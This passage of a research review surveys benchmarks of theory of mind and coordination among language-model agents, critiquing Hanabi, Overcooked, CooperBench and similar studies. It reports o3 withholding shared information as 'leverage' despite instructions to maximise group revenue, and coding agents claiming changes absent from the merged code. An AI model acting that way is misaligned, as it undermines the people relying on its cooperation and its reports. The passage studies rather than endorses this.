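Lupu and colleagues chose a word game because it requires no mathematics, spatial reasoning or long texts. Even so, the language models played worse than people and worse than a simple program based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. As Alice, the program picks hints close to the keyword, and as Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword. Two copies with the same embeddings coordinate very well. But when Alice and Bob had different embeddings and Alice could choose among more than 128 hints per keyword, most games ended because Bob misunderstood. A good score in self-play may therefore show only that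 the two players are alike. The same caution applies to the word game of Rocca and colleagues.

Testers can also question a player during a game of Decrypto. After Alice has given her hints, they ask her to predict Eve's guess. If Alice predicts that Eve will guess the code, she should have given different hints, so her answer can show that her move was inconsistent with her own prediction. In another experiment, testers show Eve the keywords and ask what she believed before seeing them, or what a second interceptor who has not seen them would believe. Lupu and colleagues report that the reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these experiments than older models.

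*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 160 workplace situations in which three to five agents, all run by the same model, must decide what to tell colleagues and what to ask them. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave. Agents can write to everyone or only to particular colleagues. Each has a list of facts it may share, a list of secrets and a directory of who is likely to know what, but must work out for itself what to ask.

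A language model scores agents on four things: whether they share the right facts with the right people, whether they ask the right questions, how quickly they obtain what they need, and how often they seriously breach privacy. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very poor result on one measure pulls the whole score towards zero. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.53 out of 1, the best result among six models. Every model scored lowest on asking questions, between 0.13 and 0.32 across all prompts. In about 80% of the missed inquiries, the agent had never asked.

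However, the low scores for asking may understate how well the agents did, because the judge counts only deliberate questions and ignores information that a colleague volunteers. GPT-5 scored 0.22 for asking but 0.98 for speed, so its agents obtained much of what they needed early and may have had less reason to ask.

### Do measured beliefs explain success?

If agents fail because they do not think about others, making them do so explicitly should help. To test this, YS and colleagues had each agent keep notes on what every other agent knew, wanted and thought of it. With GPT-4o, this raised the overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. Because the notes might have helped simply by keeping the agent organised, they also ran a control in which the agent kept notes of the same structure and length about its own plans. These agents scored 0.33, which suggests that more than half of the improvement came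 from keeping notes of any kind.

Agents that kept notes about others shared information better and committed fewer serious breaches of privacy (2.7% against 7.1%), but agents that kept notes about their own plans were better at asking questions (0.33 against 0.27). Thinking about what others know seems to have helped GPT-4o decide what to tell them more than what to ask them.

*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) presents an agent design that forms explicit hypotheses about other agents and scores them by how well they predict behaviour. For example, suppose an agent playing rock, paper, scissors considers two hypotheses: that its opponent always plays rock, and that its opponent copies the agent's last move. If the agent plays paper and the opponent plays paper in the next round, the copying hypothesis's score rises and the rock hypothesis's score falls. The agent can then use the copying hypothesis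 to predict the opponent's next move and choose its own.

Such a design also lets a tester compare the agent's predictions with its moves, as Riemer and colleagues did, and see which hypothesis each prediction was based on.

Having agents state their beliefs does not always improve results. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. A district loses health when it runs short of supplies, and the score is the average health at the end. The researchers could add an instruction to the prompt to predict the other agents' plans, and another to state the agent's own beliefs about the situation. A logic program then checked those stated beliefs for contradictions.

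GPT-4o did well with or without these additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the predictions alone, but less capable models often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison shows what happens when agents write down beliefs, but testing whether accurate beliefs lead to success requires comparing the accuracy of an agent's beliefs with its results on the same task.

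Slater and colleagues' paired tasks come closest to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved its goals in 52% of the false-belief tasks where it had answered all the questions correctly, and in 31% of those where it had not. GPT-5 achieved its goals in 82% and 73% respectively. This suggests that measured beliefs explain some of the success, to an extent that depends on the model. GPT-5 usually succeeded even when it had not answered every question correctly. One possible reason is that a model that acts can choose a simple way to reach its goal, while the question version gives it a fixed story. Slater and colleagues suggest another reason, that training models as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

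### What else a game score reflects

The main weakness of these tests is that a game score also reflects planning, memory and the ability to follow rules. An agent that understands its opponent may still lose because it makes an illegal move, and an agent may also win because its opponent makes one.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition held for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four text-based games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players can talk before each round. In Codenames, one player gives one-word clues that a teammate must interpret. In Secret Mafia, villagers try to identify the hidden mafia members among them. The organisers released records of 29,571 games, including what each player saw and did on every turn.

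| Game | Games in the final stage | Games with at least one rule error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly an artefact, because the software replaces an invalid decision with "cooperate", so an agent that cannot format its answer looks cooperative. In Secret Mafia, the top agent among those built on small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. The agent's rank may therefore reflect its ability to avoid mistakes more than its understanding of other players.

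*MINDGAMES* therefore reports each agent's own errors separately from those of its opponents. If more than about 30% of games contain errors, and the games that break off typically do so before half their normal length, it recommends treating the ranking as a measure of how well agents survive their opponents' failures. It also provides a fixed set of fairly reliable agents as opponents for new entrants. These steps help with rule-following, but they don't separate theory of mind from planning or memory. A network with only 6.8 million parameters, trained with the help of language models, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games, so an agent can play that game well without explicitly reasoning about its opponent.

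Another kind of control is to check whether agents can do a task when nobody has to work out what anyone else knows. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household. Each agent has private information, and agents may be confined to certain rooms, limited to a few messages or able to write only to certain partners. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues run it with all private information revealed to every agent. They reject the task if the agents still fail, because the problem then probably lies in navigation or handling objects.

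They describe what agents need to know with an operator K. If φ is the fact that a bowl is on the table, K_B(φ) means that agent B knows this, because B has seen the bowl or received a message about it. K_A(K_B(φ)) means that agent A knows that B knows. The tasks contain up to three such layers. Whether a run succeeds depends only on the physical result, such as where the bowl is. At the end, the agents also answer questions about what the others know, so that each run yields both a functional and a literal score. These are the averages for four of the seven models, on a standard and a hard set:

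| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions passed | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. They examined a sample of failures by hand and traced 93% to problems such as withholding information and disregarding a partner's limitations.

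The results on the hard set fit this conclusion, but those on the standard set do not, because both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they passed the questions. The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard set helps to explain the difference. An agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and leading models had failed to complete 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favours tasks that models cannot complete, but not questions that they cannot answer, so the gap on the hard set is partly a result of how the examples were selected.

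The full-information check is useful but incomplete. Revealing everything also removes the need to send messages and remember who has received them, so a failure in the normal version may still come from poor planning or memory. The check also selects tasks that some agents can do with full information, but these may be too hard for other agents. A stricter test would give every model both versions and score each model only on the tasks it can do with full information, as Wu and colleagues count only the tasks that a model can solve alone.

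## Coordination games with a shared goal

In the word game with the tailor and the surgeon, the right choice depended on what each player knew about the other. Some coordination games are simpler. Suppose two people who cannot talk must each choose Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening. If they choose the same time, both get ten points; otherwise neither gets any. No time is worth more points than another, so the players need a focal point.

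### Coordinating without messages

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 28 questions of this kind. Economists had earlier put the same questions to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, which provides a human baseline. Each question comes with one of three instructions. "Pick" asks the player to choose an option, with no reward for matching anyone. "Guess" rewards the player for guessing a partner's choice. "Coordinate" rewards both players if they choose the same option.

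The measure of success is the probability that two players match. If both choose independently, and each chooses option i with probability pᵢ, they both choose option i with probability pᵢ². The total is

P(match) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

If two players each pick one of five times at random, the probability that they pick the same one is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If 60% of players choose Saturday night and 10% choose each of the other four times, the probability doubles to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

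In a sample of n players, of whom mⱼ chose option j, the share of pairs that match is Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1). Subtracting 1 avoids pairing a player with itself. Aharon and colleagues multiply this share by the number of options to get a normalised index. On this index, random choice scores about 1 however many options there are, and full agreement on one of five options scores 5. The Saturday night example scores about 2.

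The main analysis covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The table gives the average index among people and among models of the same family.

| | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, "pick" | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, "coordinate" | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, "pick" | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
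| Nottingham, "coordinate" | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that language models have a remarkable ability to coordinate without communication. The "pick" rows suggest a more modest conclusion, because the models agreed almost as often when they had no reason to. In Nottingham, the instruction to coordinate raised the index by 0.98 for humans, but by only 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than from thinking about a partner. One such habit is choosing the first option in the list, which GPT-oss-120B often did even after long reasoning. This works only if the partner sees the list in the same order.

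The paper is also inconsistent about Nottingham. It states that people outperformed the models, even when the models came from one family, but Llama did better than people in the paper's averages.

Models with a high index may also fail to match with people. One question has the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When asked to coordinate, people mostly chose Florida and had an index of 2.88. Models told to choose the option most different from the others had an index of 2.86, but they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. For two players with different habits, the probability of a match is Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the second player chooses option i. Suppose 80% of people choose Florida, 80% of models choose Ontario, and the rest of each group divide evenly among the other options. Two people match 65% of the time, and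 so do two models, but a person and a model match less than 9% of the time, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

Aharon and colleagues also combined human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under the instruction to coordinate, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than that of people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. A "culture" prompt, which told the model that it came from the same city as its human partner and should consider what people there would choose, reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. This prompt also raised agreement among the models themselves. However, it does not test cultural knowledge alone, because the ordinary prompt had said that the partner was another language model.

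More reasoning did not help. When one question asked for a year from a list, people tended to choose 2000. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. The reason is clever, but few partners would expect it.

In another of their games, two players divide discs on a board without communicating, and both lose points over any disc on which they disagree. Each also wants discs for itself, so the goal is only partly shared. GPT-oss-120B paired with human data earned a combined 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. Replacing the model with a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player raised the total to 65.6, so a player can do better than the model without reasoning about the partner.

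### What Hanabi and Overcooked demand

Most shared-goal tests involve more than one decision, and two games dominate the research. In Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in them, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint about the colour or number of a teammate's cards. The team starts with eight hints and three lives. It regains a hint when a player discards a card and loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

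Hanabi is difficult because a hint has to convey more than its literal meaning. Suppose Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Bob has to work out why she gave him a hint about that card. She may want him to play it now, or she may be warning him not to discard it. Alice has to predict which of these Bob will assume. Hanabi therefore mainly tests whether players can infer intentions from very limited messages.

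In Overcooked-AI, the usual research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to work out what the other has seen. They have to divide the work, keep out of each other's way and coordinate when and where they move. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates them and they must pass ingredients and plates across it.

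### LLM-Coordination and its questions

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on both games and on two maze chases, one where a pair of agents tries to catch an opponent and one where the pair tries to escape. The published version came out in 2025, and the models it tested are now old.

GPT-4-turbo outscored reinforcement learning agents on three of five Overcooked layouts. It scored 180 on Forced Coordination, where the best trained agent scored 169.5, but only 140 on Coordination Ring, where the best trained agent scored 190.8. In Hanabi it averaged 13.3 points, compared with about 24 for the trained agents.

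The Hanabi score depended heavily on the harness, which made GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's actions before choosing a move and then check that the move was not a fatal mistake. The model scored 10.3 without the interpretation step and 4.3 without either step. Interpretation also seemed to help in the escape game, where the success rate was 83% with it and 50% without it. But each rate comes from only six trials, three in each of two situations, so the difference is two games.

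To find out where the difficulty lay, Agashe and colleagues wrote CoordQA, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. They chose 66 situations from the four games and asked three questions about each:

- Environment comprehension: what is true of the current situation, for example how many objects of a certain kind there are.
- Theory of mind: what the partner intends or needs.
- Joint planning: which action is best for the team now.

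In one situation, the blue cook is about to put the third onion into the pot, and the green cook must decide what to do next. A model may correctly infer that the soup will soon start cooking and that blue is handling the onions, yet fail to infer that green should fetch a plate.

GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly and also did well on theory of mind, but no model reached 40% on joint planning, and some open models did worse there than random guessing. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, because models could often describe the partner's intentions without finding the right action. Agashe and colleagues kept only questions with one clear best answer, which makes the scoring reliable but excludes the situations most like the choice among five times, where the best action depends on what the partner will do and several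 answers could be right.

### Newer models on Hanabi

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, tried to measure theory of mind during play. Five copies of a model played together. Whenever one gave a hint, it recorded its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint, and the recipient recorded its actual interpretation. A language model then scored how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason (the first-order score) and the hinter's expectation (the second-order score).

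Models were much better at interpreting hints (first-order) than at predicting how hints would be interpreted (second-order). DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on the former and 68 on the latter. Across 14 models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (r = 0.76) than with second-order ones (r = 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should give priority to interpreting partners correctly. This goes further than the data allow, because with 14 models the two correlations are too close to rank with any confidence, and stronger models may simply be better at both the game and the explanations. There are also exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which interpreted hints better than Qwen3-30B (82 against 73) but earned only about 1.8 points out of 25 per game, against 4.9.

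DeepSeek-R1 had the best game score in that study, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.2 for the same model with a simple prompt, and notes that SPIN-Bench, another benchmark, gave it 6. These scores do not all come from teams of the same size, but team size is unlikely to explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 did better than any other model with the simple prompt in Ramesh and colleagues' five-player games.

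Seventeen models played in teams of two to five, with 40 games per model and the same shuffled decks for all. The three harnesses differ in how much help they give the model. The first gives only the current state of the game, including what each player has learned from hints. The second adds a list of what every hidden card could still be, strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The third removes these additions, and the model must keep its own notes on what everyone knows and update them each turn.

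With the first harness, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and other models below 10. The second harness raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.9 points but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.1, so advice that helps one model may confuse another. When the strongest models had to keep their own notes instead, o3 lost about 1.2 points and both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7. This comparison helps separate how well models track the game from how well they decide what to do. Poor tracking clearly lowers scores, but it cannot be the only problem, because the best models reached only 15 to 18 points even when given the full list, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so the results may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

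### Kitchens where one cook is not enough

In many kitchen tests, one agent can do all the work while the other stands idle. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving two agents separate halves of the kitchen with different equipment. They share only a counter. Only one agent knows the recipe, so it has to tell the other what to fetch or chop. The 30 tasks fall into six levels based on how many collaborative actions they require.

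Sun and colleagues wrote out the action sequences that solve each task and compare each agent's actions with them:

Progress = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

Here m is the number of actions in the correct sequence, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number of correct actions it completed in order. The constant β, set to 0.95, controls the penalty for unnecessary actions. If the correct sequence has eight actions and an agent completes the first six but takes ten actions in all, its progress is 0.67. A request to a partner counts as successful if the requested actions would raise the partner's progress. Requests and responses therefore get separate scores, which a count of finished dishes cannot provide.

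GPT-4o completed 94% of the easiest tasks, 68% at level three, 34% at level four and 2% at level five. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. Similarly, the agents in SOTOPIA-TOM seldom asked questions.

Models handled the first collaborative action well and later ones badly. When Sun and colleagues rearranged a task so that a difficult later action came first, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did much better on that action. This suggests that the models struggled mainly because they failed to track their progress through the recipe, rather than because they had a poor understanding of their partner. Sun and colleagues also suggest that larger models do better on easy tasks by memorising patterns, but they did not test this directly.

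Kitchen tasks can still be difficult for much newer models. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 20 kitchens that they had to read from an image. GPT-6 Astra completed 28 of 80 orders, Muse Spark 1.3 completed 23 and Claude Opus 5 completed 7. A simple script that was given the exact location of everything completed 17. Each model played each kitchen once, with low reasoning effort, so the ranking is uncertain.

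In DuoCook, a single model controls both cooks, deciding for each one separately. It has to schedule the work of both, but it never works with a partner that has its own plans. Many failures also came from misreading the picture or choosing an impossible action. Even GPT-6 Astra made these errors in about 15% of its commands. The low scores therefore measure vision and planning more than cooperation.

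### Success through memorised conventions

Researchers have used Overcooked-AI since 2019 and Hanabi since at least 2017. The games' rules, layouts and strategies are public, and newer models have probably seen them in training. Two copies of a model may therefore succeed because they learned the same convention, such as that a hint about a single card in Hanabi means "play it". A convention is a good way to coordinate, but it fails with a partner who does not share it, so researchers also test agents with unfamiliar partners (zero-shot coordination).

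Ramesh and colleagues argue that their models are not just memorising solutions, because the models play reasonably well in teams of every size and without a record of earlier turns. This is good evidence that the models have not memorised specific positions, but it does not rule out memorised conventions, which would work in any position and with any number of players.

Their own training experiment shows how much exposure to a game can matter. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, with ratings of the possible moves. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini, while its results in mathematics hardly changed. Some of what it learned carried over to a different game, in which ten agents each propose a number and hear only whether their total is too high or too low. The share of those games won rose from 61% to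 73%.

A tester could look for memorised conventions by changing a rule that the conventions depend on. If the stacks in Hanabi ran from 5 down to 1, a player that reasons about why its partner gave a hint should adjust, while one that follows a familiar convention may play its 1s at the start and lose lives. Ramesh and colleagues did not run this kind of control.

New layouts would serve the same purpose in Overcooked. With only five fixed layouts, which agent seems to perform better can also depend on the layout chosen, as it did in the comparison between GPT-4-turbo and the trained agents.

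Short episodes are a further limit. A DuoCook run has only four orders, and Hanabi ends when the deck runs out. The reason is partly practical, since Ramesh and colleagues found that a full record of prompts and answers became too long for the models in games of more than 30 turns. But if every game starts afresh, an agent has little time to notice that its partner uses hints in an unusual way, and it cannot apply that knowledge in later games.

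## Tests of communication between agents

In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, so a team that plays well has almost certainly used its hints. In most other tests with a message channel, it is harder to tell whether the messages affect the agents' actions, because two agents may discuss a plan at length and then each do what they would have done anyway.

### Muting, scrambling and scripting

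To measure how much communication helps, a tester can start by blocking the agents' messages. In the door test, an agent then has to guess the other half of the code from 100 possibilities, so with ten turns the two agents will open the door at most 10% of the time. If they open it 90% of the time when they can write to each other, the messages account for at least 80 percentage points.

Comparing performance with and without messages is less reliable if muting the agents also changes something else. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a neural network may fail just because its input looks unfamiliar, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. They trained small networks from scratch, but a language model can have a similar problem if it is told to expect messages from a partner and none arrive, because it may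 spend its turns waiting. The tester should therefore tell the agents that the channel is closed.

Scrambling replaces each message with one from another run, so that A reads "my digits are 58" although B wrote "73". This makes the content useless but keeps the amount and style of text about the same. If the results stay the same, the content did not matter. If they get worse, the agents relied on it, but part of the drop may come from false information, which can do more harm than no message.

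The tester can also replace one agent with a script. They can script B to always send its digits on the first turn and check whether A uses them, or script A to ask a clear question and check whether B answers.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. In the door test, B signals if its message varies with its digits, and A listens if the code it types varies with B's message.

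One way to measure either part is mutual information, which expresses how much knowing a message m reduces uncertainty about an action a:

I = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the probability that action a and message m occur together. Suppose a driver announces "left" or "right" equally often. If the other driver keeps to the announced side 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the other driver ignores the announcements, it is 0.

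The mutual information between messages and the sender's own actions is called speaker consistency, and it measures signalling. The mutual information between messages and the receiver's actions can measure listening, but averaging over different situations can hide the effect. Suppose B should match A's announced choice in half of the games and choose the opposite in the other half. If B does this perfectly, it will choose "left" after half of the "left" messages and half of the "right" messages. The mutual information over all games is then 0, even though B used every message.

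Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. The tester changes only the message in a given situation and records how the receiver's action probabilities change. With a language model, the tester can run the prompt many times with each version of the message.

Lowe and colleagues used this measure on pairs of agents trained to play simple games with payoff tables. The payoffs changed at random every round, and each agent could send the other one symbol before acting. One agent clearly learned to signal its next action, yet changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. When they scrambled all messages during training, so that signalling could not help, speaker consistency in the smallest games was 0.198, compared with 0.202 without scrambling.

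The signals were a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message, and those layers sorted situations by the action the agent was going to take. When separate networks chose the action and the message, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. Language models could easily give the same false impression of communication, because a model writes its messages and actions from the same prompt. Its announcements will often match its actions whether or not anyone reads them.

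Researchers disagree about what counts as listening. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a message has to influence the receiver. *Emergent Language* (2024) also counts a message that the receiver considers and then rejects. The difference matters for language models because an agent that checks a colleague's mistaken claim and rejects it has done well, even though its action did not change. A tester can send some agents a true claim and others a false one, and agents that listen well will act only on the true claim.

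### Sharing information when it costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues apply scripting to a whole team of ten copies of one model. Each agent has two tasks at a time, with four pieces of information per task. There are 100 pieces in all, and each agent starts with a different set. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each completed task it submits, and sending information neither earns nor costs anything.

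Yadav and colleagues deliberately removed the usual obstacles to sharing information, such as message costs and competing interests, so that these could not easily explain a failure to share. A selfish agent has no reason either to share or to withhold, so the only reason to share is the instruction to maximise the group's total revenue.

Each task takes two rounds, because an agent requests what it needs in one round and can submit the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds, which is the ceiling. The program that always asks, answers and submits averaged 204, because copies spread and agents sometimes already had what a new task required.

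The table gives each model's results as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five runs. The system sends all requests in the middle column and answers all requests in the last column.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
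| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3 came close to the ceiling when the system answered all requests, so it could ask for information and submit finished work. It did no better than without automation when the system made all the requests, so the problem arose when o3 had to answer other agents. GPT-4.1-mini did badly under all three conditions, which suggests a more general difficulty with the task.

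In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, o3 cooperated less than the weaker o3-mini, but across all eight models the correlation between general capability and results was close to zero (r = 0.16). With so few models, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not provide for trade.

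They then tried three changes. The first spelled out the best policy: request everything the agent needs, send what others request and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared truthfully. The third hid the other agents' revenues and the public notices, and removed the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows how each change affected the number of tasks completed by six of the models.

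| Model | Explicit policy | Bonus for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack competence and that bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. This fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the bonus, but GPT-5-mini, which they also classify as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. Those instructions also tell agents to send what others request, so they address unwillingness as well as lack of competence.

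### Withholding or losing track

Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini with automated requests to withholding. The case is good for o3, given its notes and its response to the bonus. It is much weaker for o3-mini, whose results changed as follows:

| o3-mini | No automation | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks, as a share of the ceiling | 50.4% | 17.2% |
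| Requests answered truthfully | 94.6% | 76.5% |
| Tasks submitted once the agent had all four pieces | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| Messages per completed task | 4.4 | 23.3 |

The drop in answers is too small to explain the result. If each request has a 76.5% chance of an answer and the system repeats unanswered requests in the next round, as it did in the experiment, all four pieces arrive after about 1.9 rounds on average instead of one. The team should then still reach about two-thirds of the ceiling. The agents also failed to submit many tasks for which they had everything they needed, a problem unrelated to withholding. Allowing for both problems gives a rough estimate of 40%, more than twice the actual result.

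The number of requests alone cannot explain o3-mini's fall in completed tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash received automated requests under the same rules and reached 86.4%. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces that its two tasks require, so each agent also receives about seven requests per round on average. This moderate load grows as requests repeat and as more agents hold copies, because the system sends each request to every agent that holds the piece. The jump in messages per task exaggerates the increase, since the number of completed tasks fell so much. Total messages rose from roughly 450 to 820 per run.

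More plausibly, o3-mini coped badly with this volume and lost track of what it had sent and which tasks were ready. When the system answered all requests, o3-mini submitted every task for which it had the pieces. Its notes also contain almost no sign of deliberate withholding (0.1%). These notes come from runs in which it completed only 27 tasks on average, so they don't just cover its better runs. But a search for set phrases can miss withholding that an agent describes in other words or does not mention.

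GPT-5-mini shows a similar pattern. When requests were automated, it answered a larger share of them (65.0%, up from 45.4%) but completed half as many tasks.

Some of the study's figures also need checking. An appendix gives o3-mini's ordinary response rate as 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini became slightly more responsive when the requests were automated. Another appendix reports runs with 20 agents, but these are doubtful evidence about the effect of load. Every response rate there is 0.85 times the rate for ten agents, even for the program that always answers, and separate measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly. The apparent collapse in submitted tasks comes from comparing two different measures, because the figures for 20 agents are completed tasks divided by 400.

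A better test would give an agent one, five or twenty requests in otherwise identical situations. An agent unwilling to share should refuse even one request, while an overloaded agent should answer one but fail when there are many. Adding a list of unanswered requests to the prompt would show whether the harness contributed to the failures.

### Two coding agents and one merged program

Yadav and colleagues' agents only have to pass on facts, whereas the agents in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) have to fit their work together. Two coding agents each add a feature to the same software. They work in separate copies of the code and cannot see each other's changes, but can send messages at any time. For example, one agent changes how a program saves images so that they remain editable, while the other adds a backup to the same process.

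When both agents have finished, the system merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, with 52 changed lines on average. Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for each set of features to make sure the features were compatible. In 77% of the tasks, however, the separately written solutions conflict when merged, so the agents usually have something to coordinate.

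The researchers compared each pair with a single agent that had to build both features. They also ran the pairs without messages. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
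| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Overall, the pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than the single agents. Elsewhere the paper gives the gap as 30%, 41% and about 50%, partly because it uses different measures. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Messages changed what the agents did, an example of positive listening, but made no significant difference to success. For most of the models, they reduced the number of conflicts between the two agents' changes. The scoring partly explains the lack of a significant difference. With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4%. When that merge failed, the system tried keeping both agents' changes wherever they conflicted, and after this step GPT-5 reached about 27% with or without messages. This automatic repair fixed many of the conflicts that messages would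 have prevented. Messages might have helped more in a project without such repairs.

Conflicts were less common when agents' messages were early and specific. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Successful pairs also mentioned more file names and line numbers. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can agree on where to work but not on what to build. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use.

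The prompt may have encouraged this. It included repeated instructions to avoid merge conflicts and to name exact files and line ranges, but much less about agreeing on a design. Testing the agents with instructions to exchange function names, inputs and expected results would show how much of the problem comes from the models rather than the prompt.

To find the causes of failure, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three groups:

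- In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not keep a promise. One said that it had added a check at certain lines, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for instance when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply.

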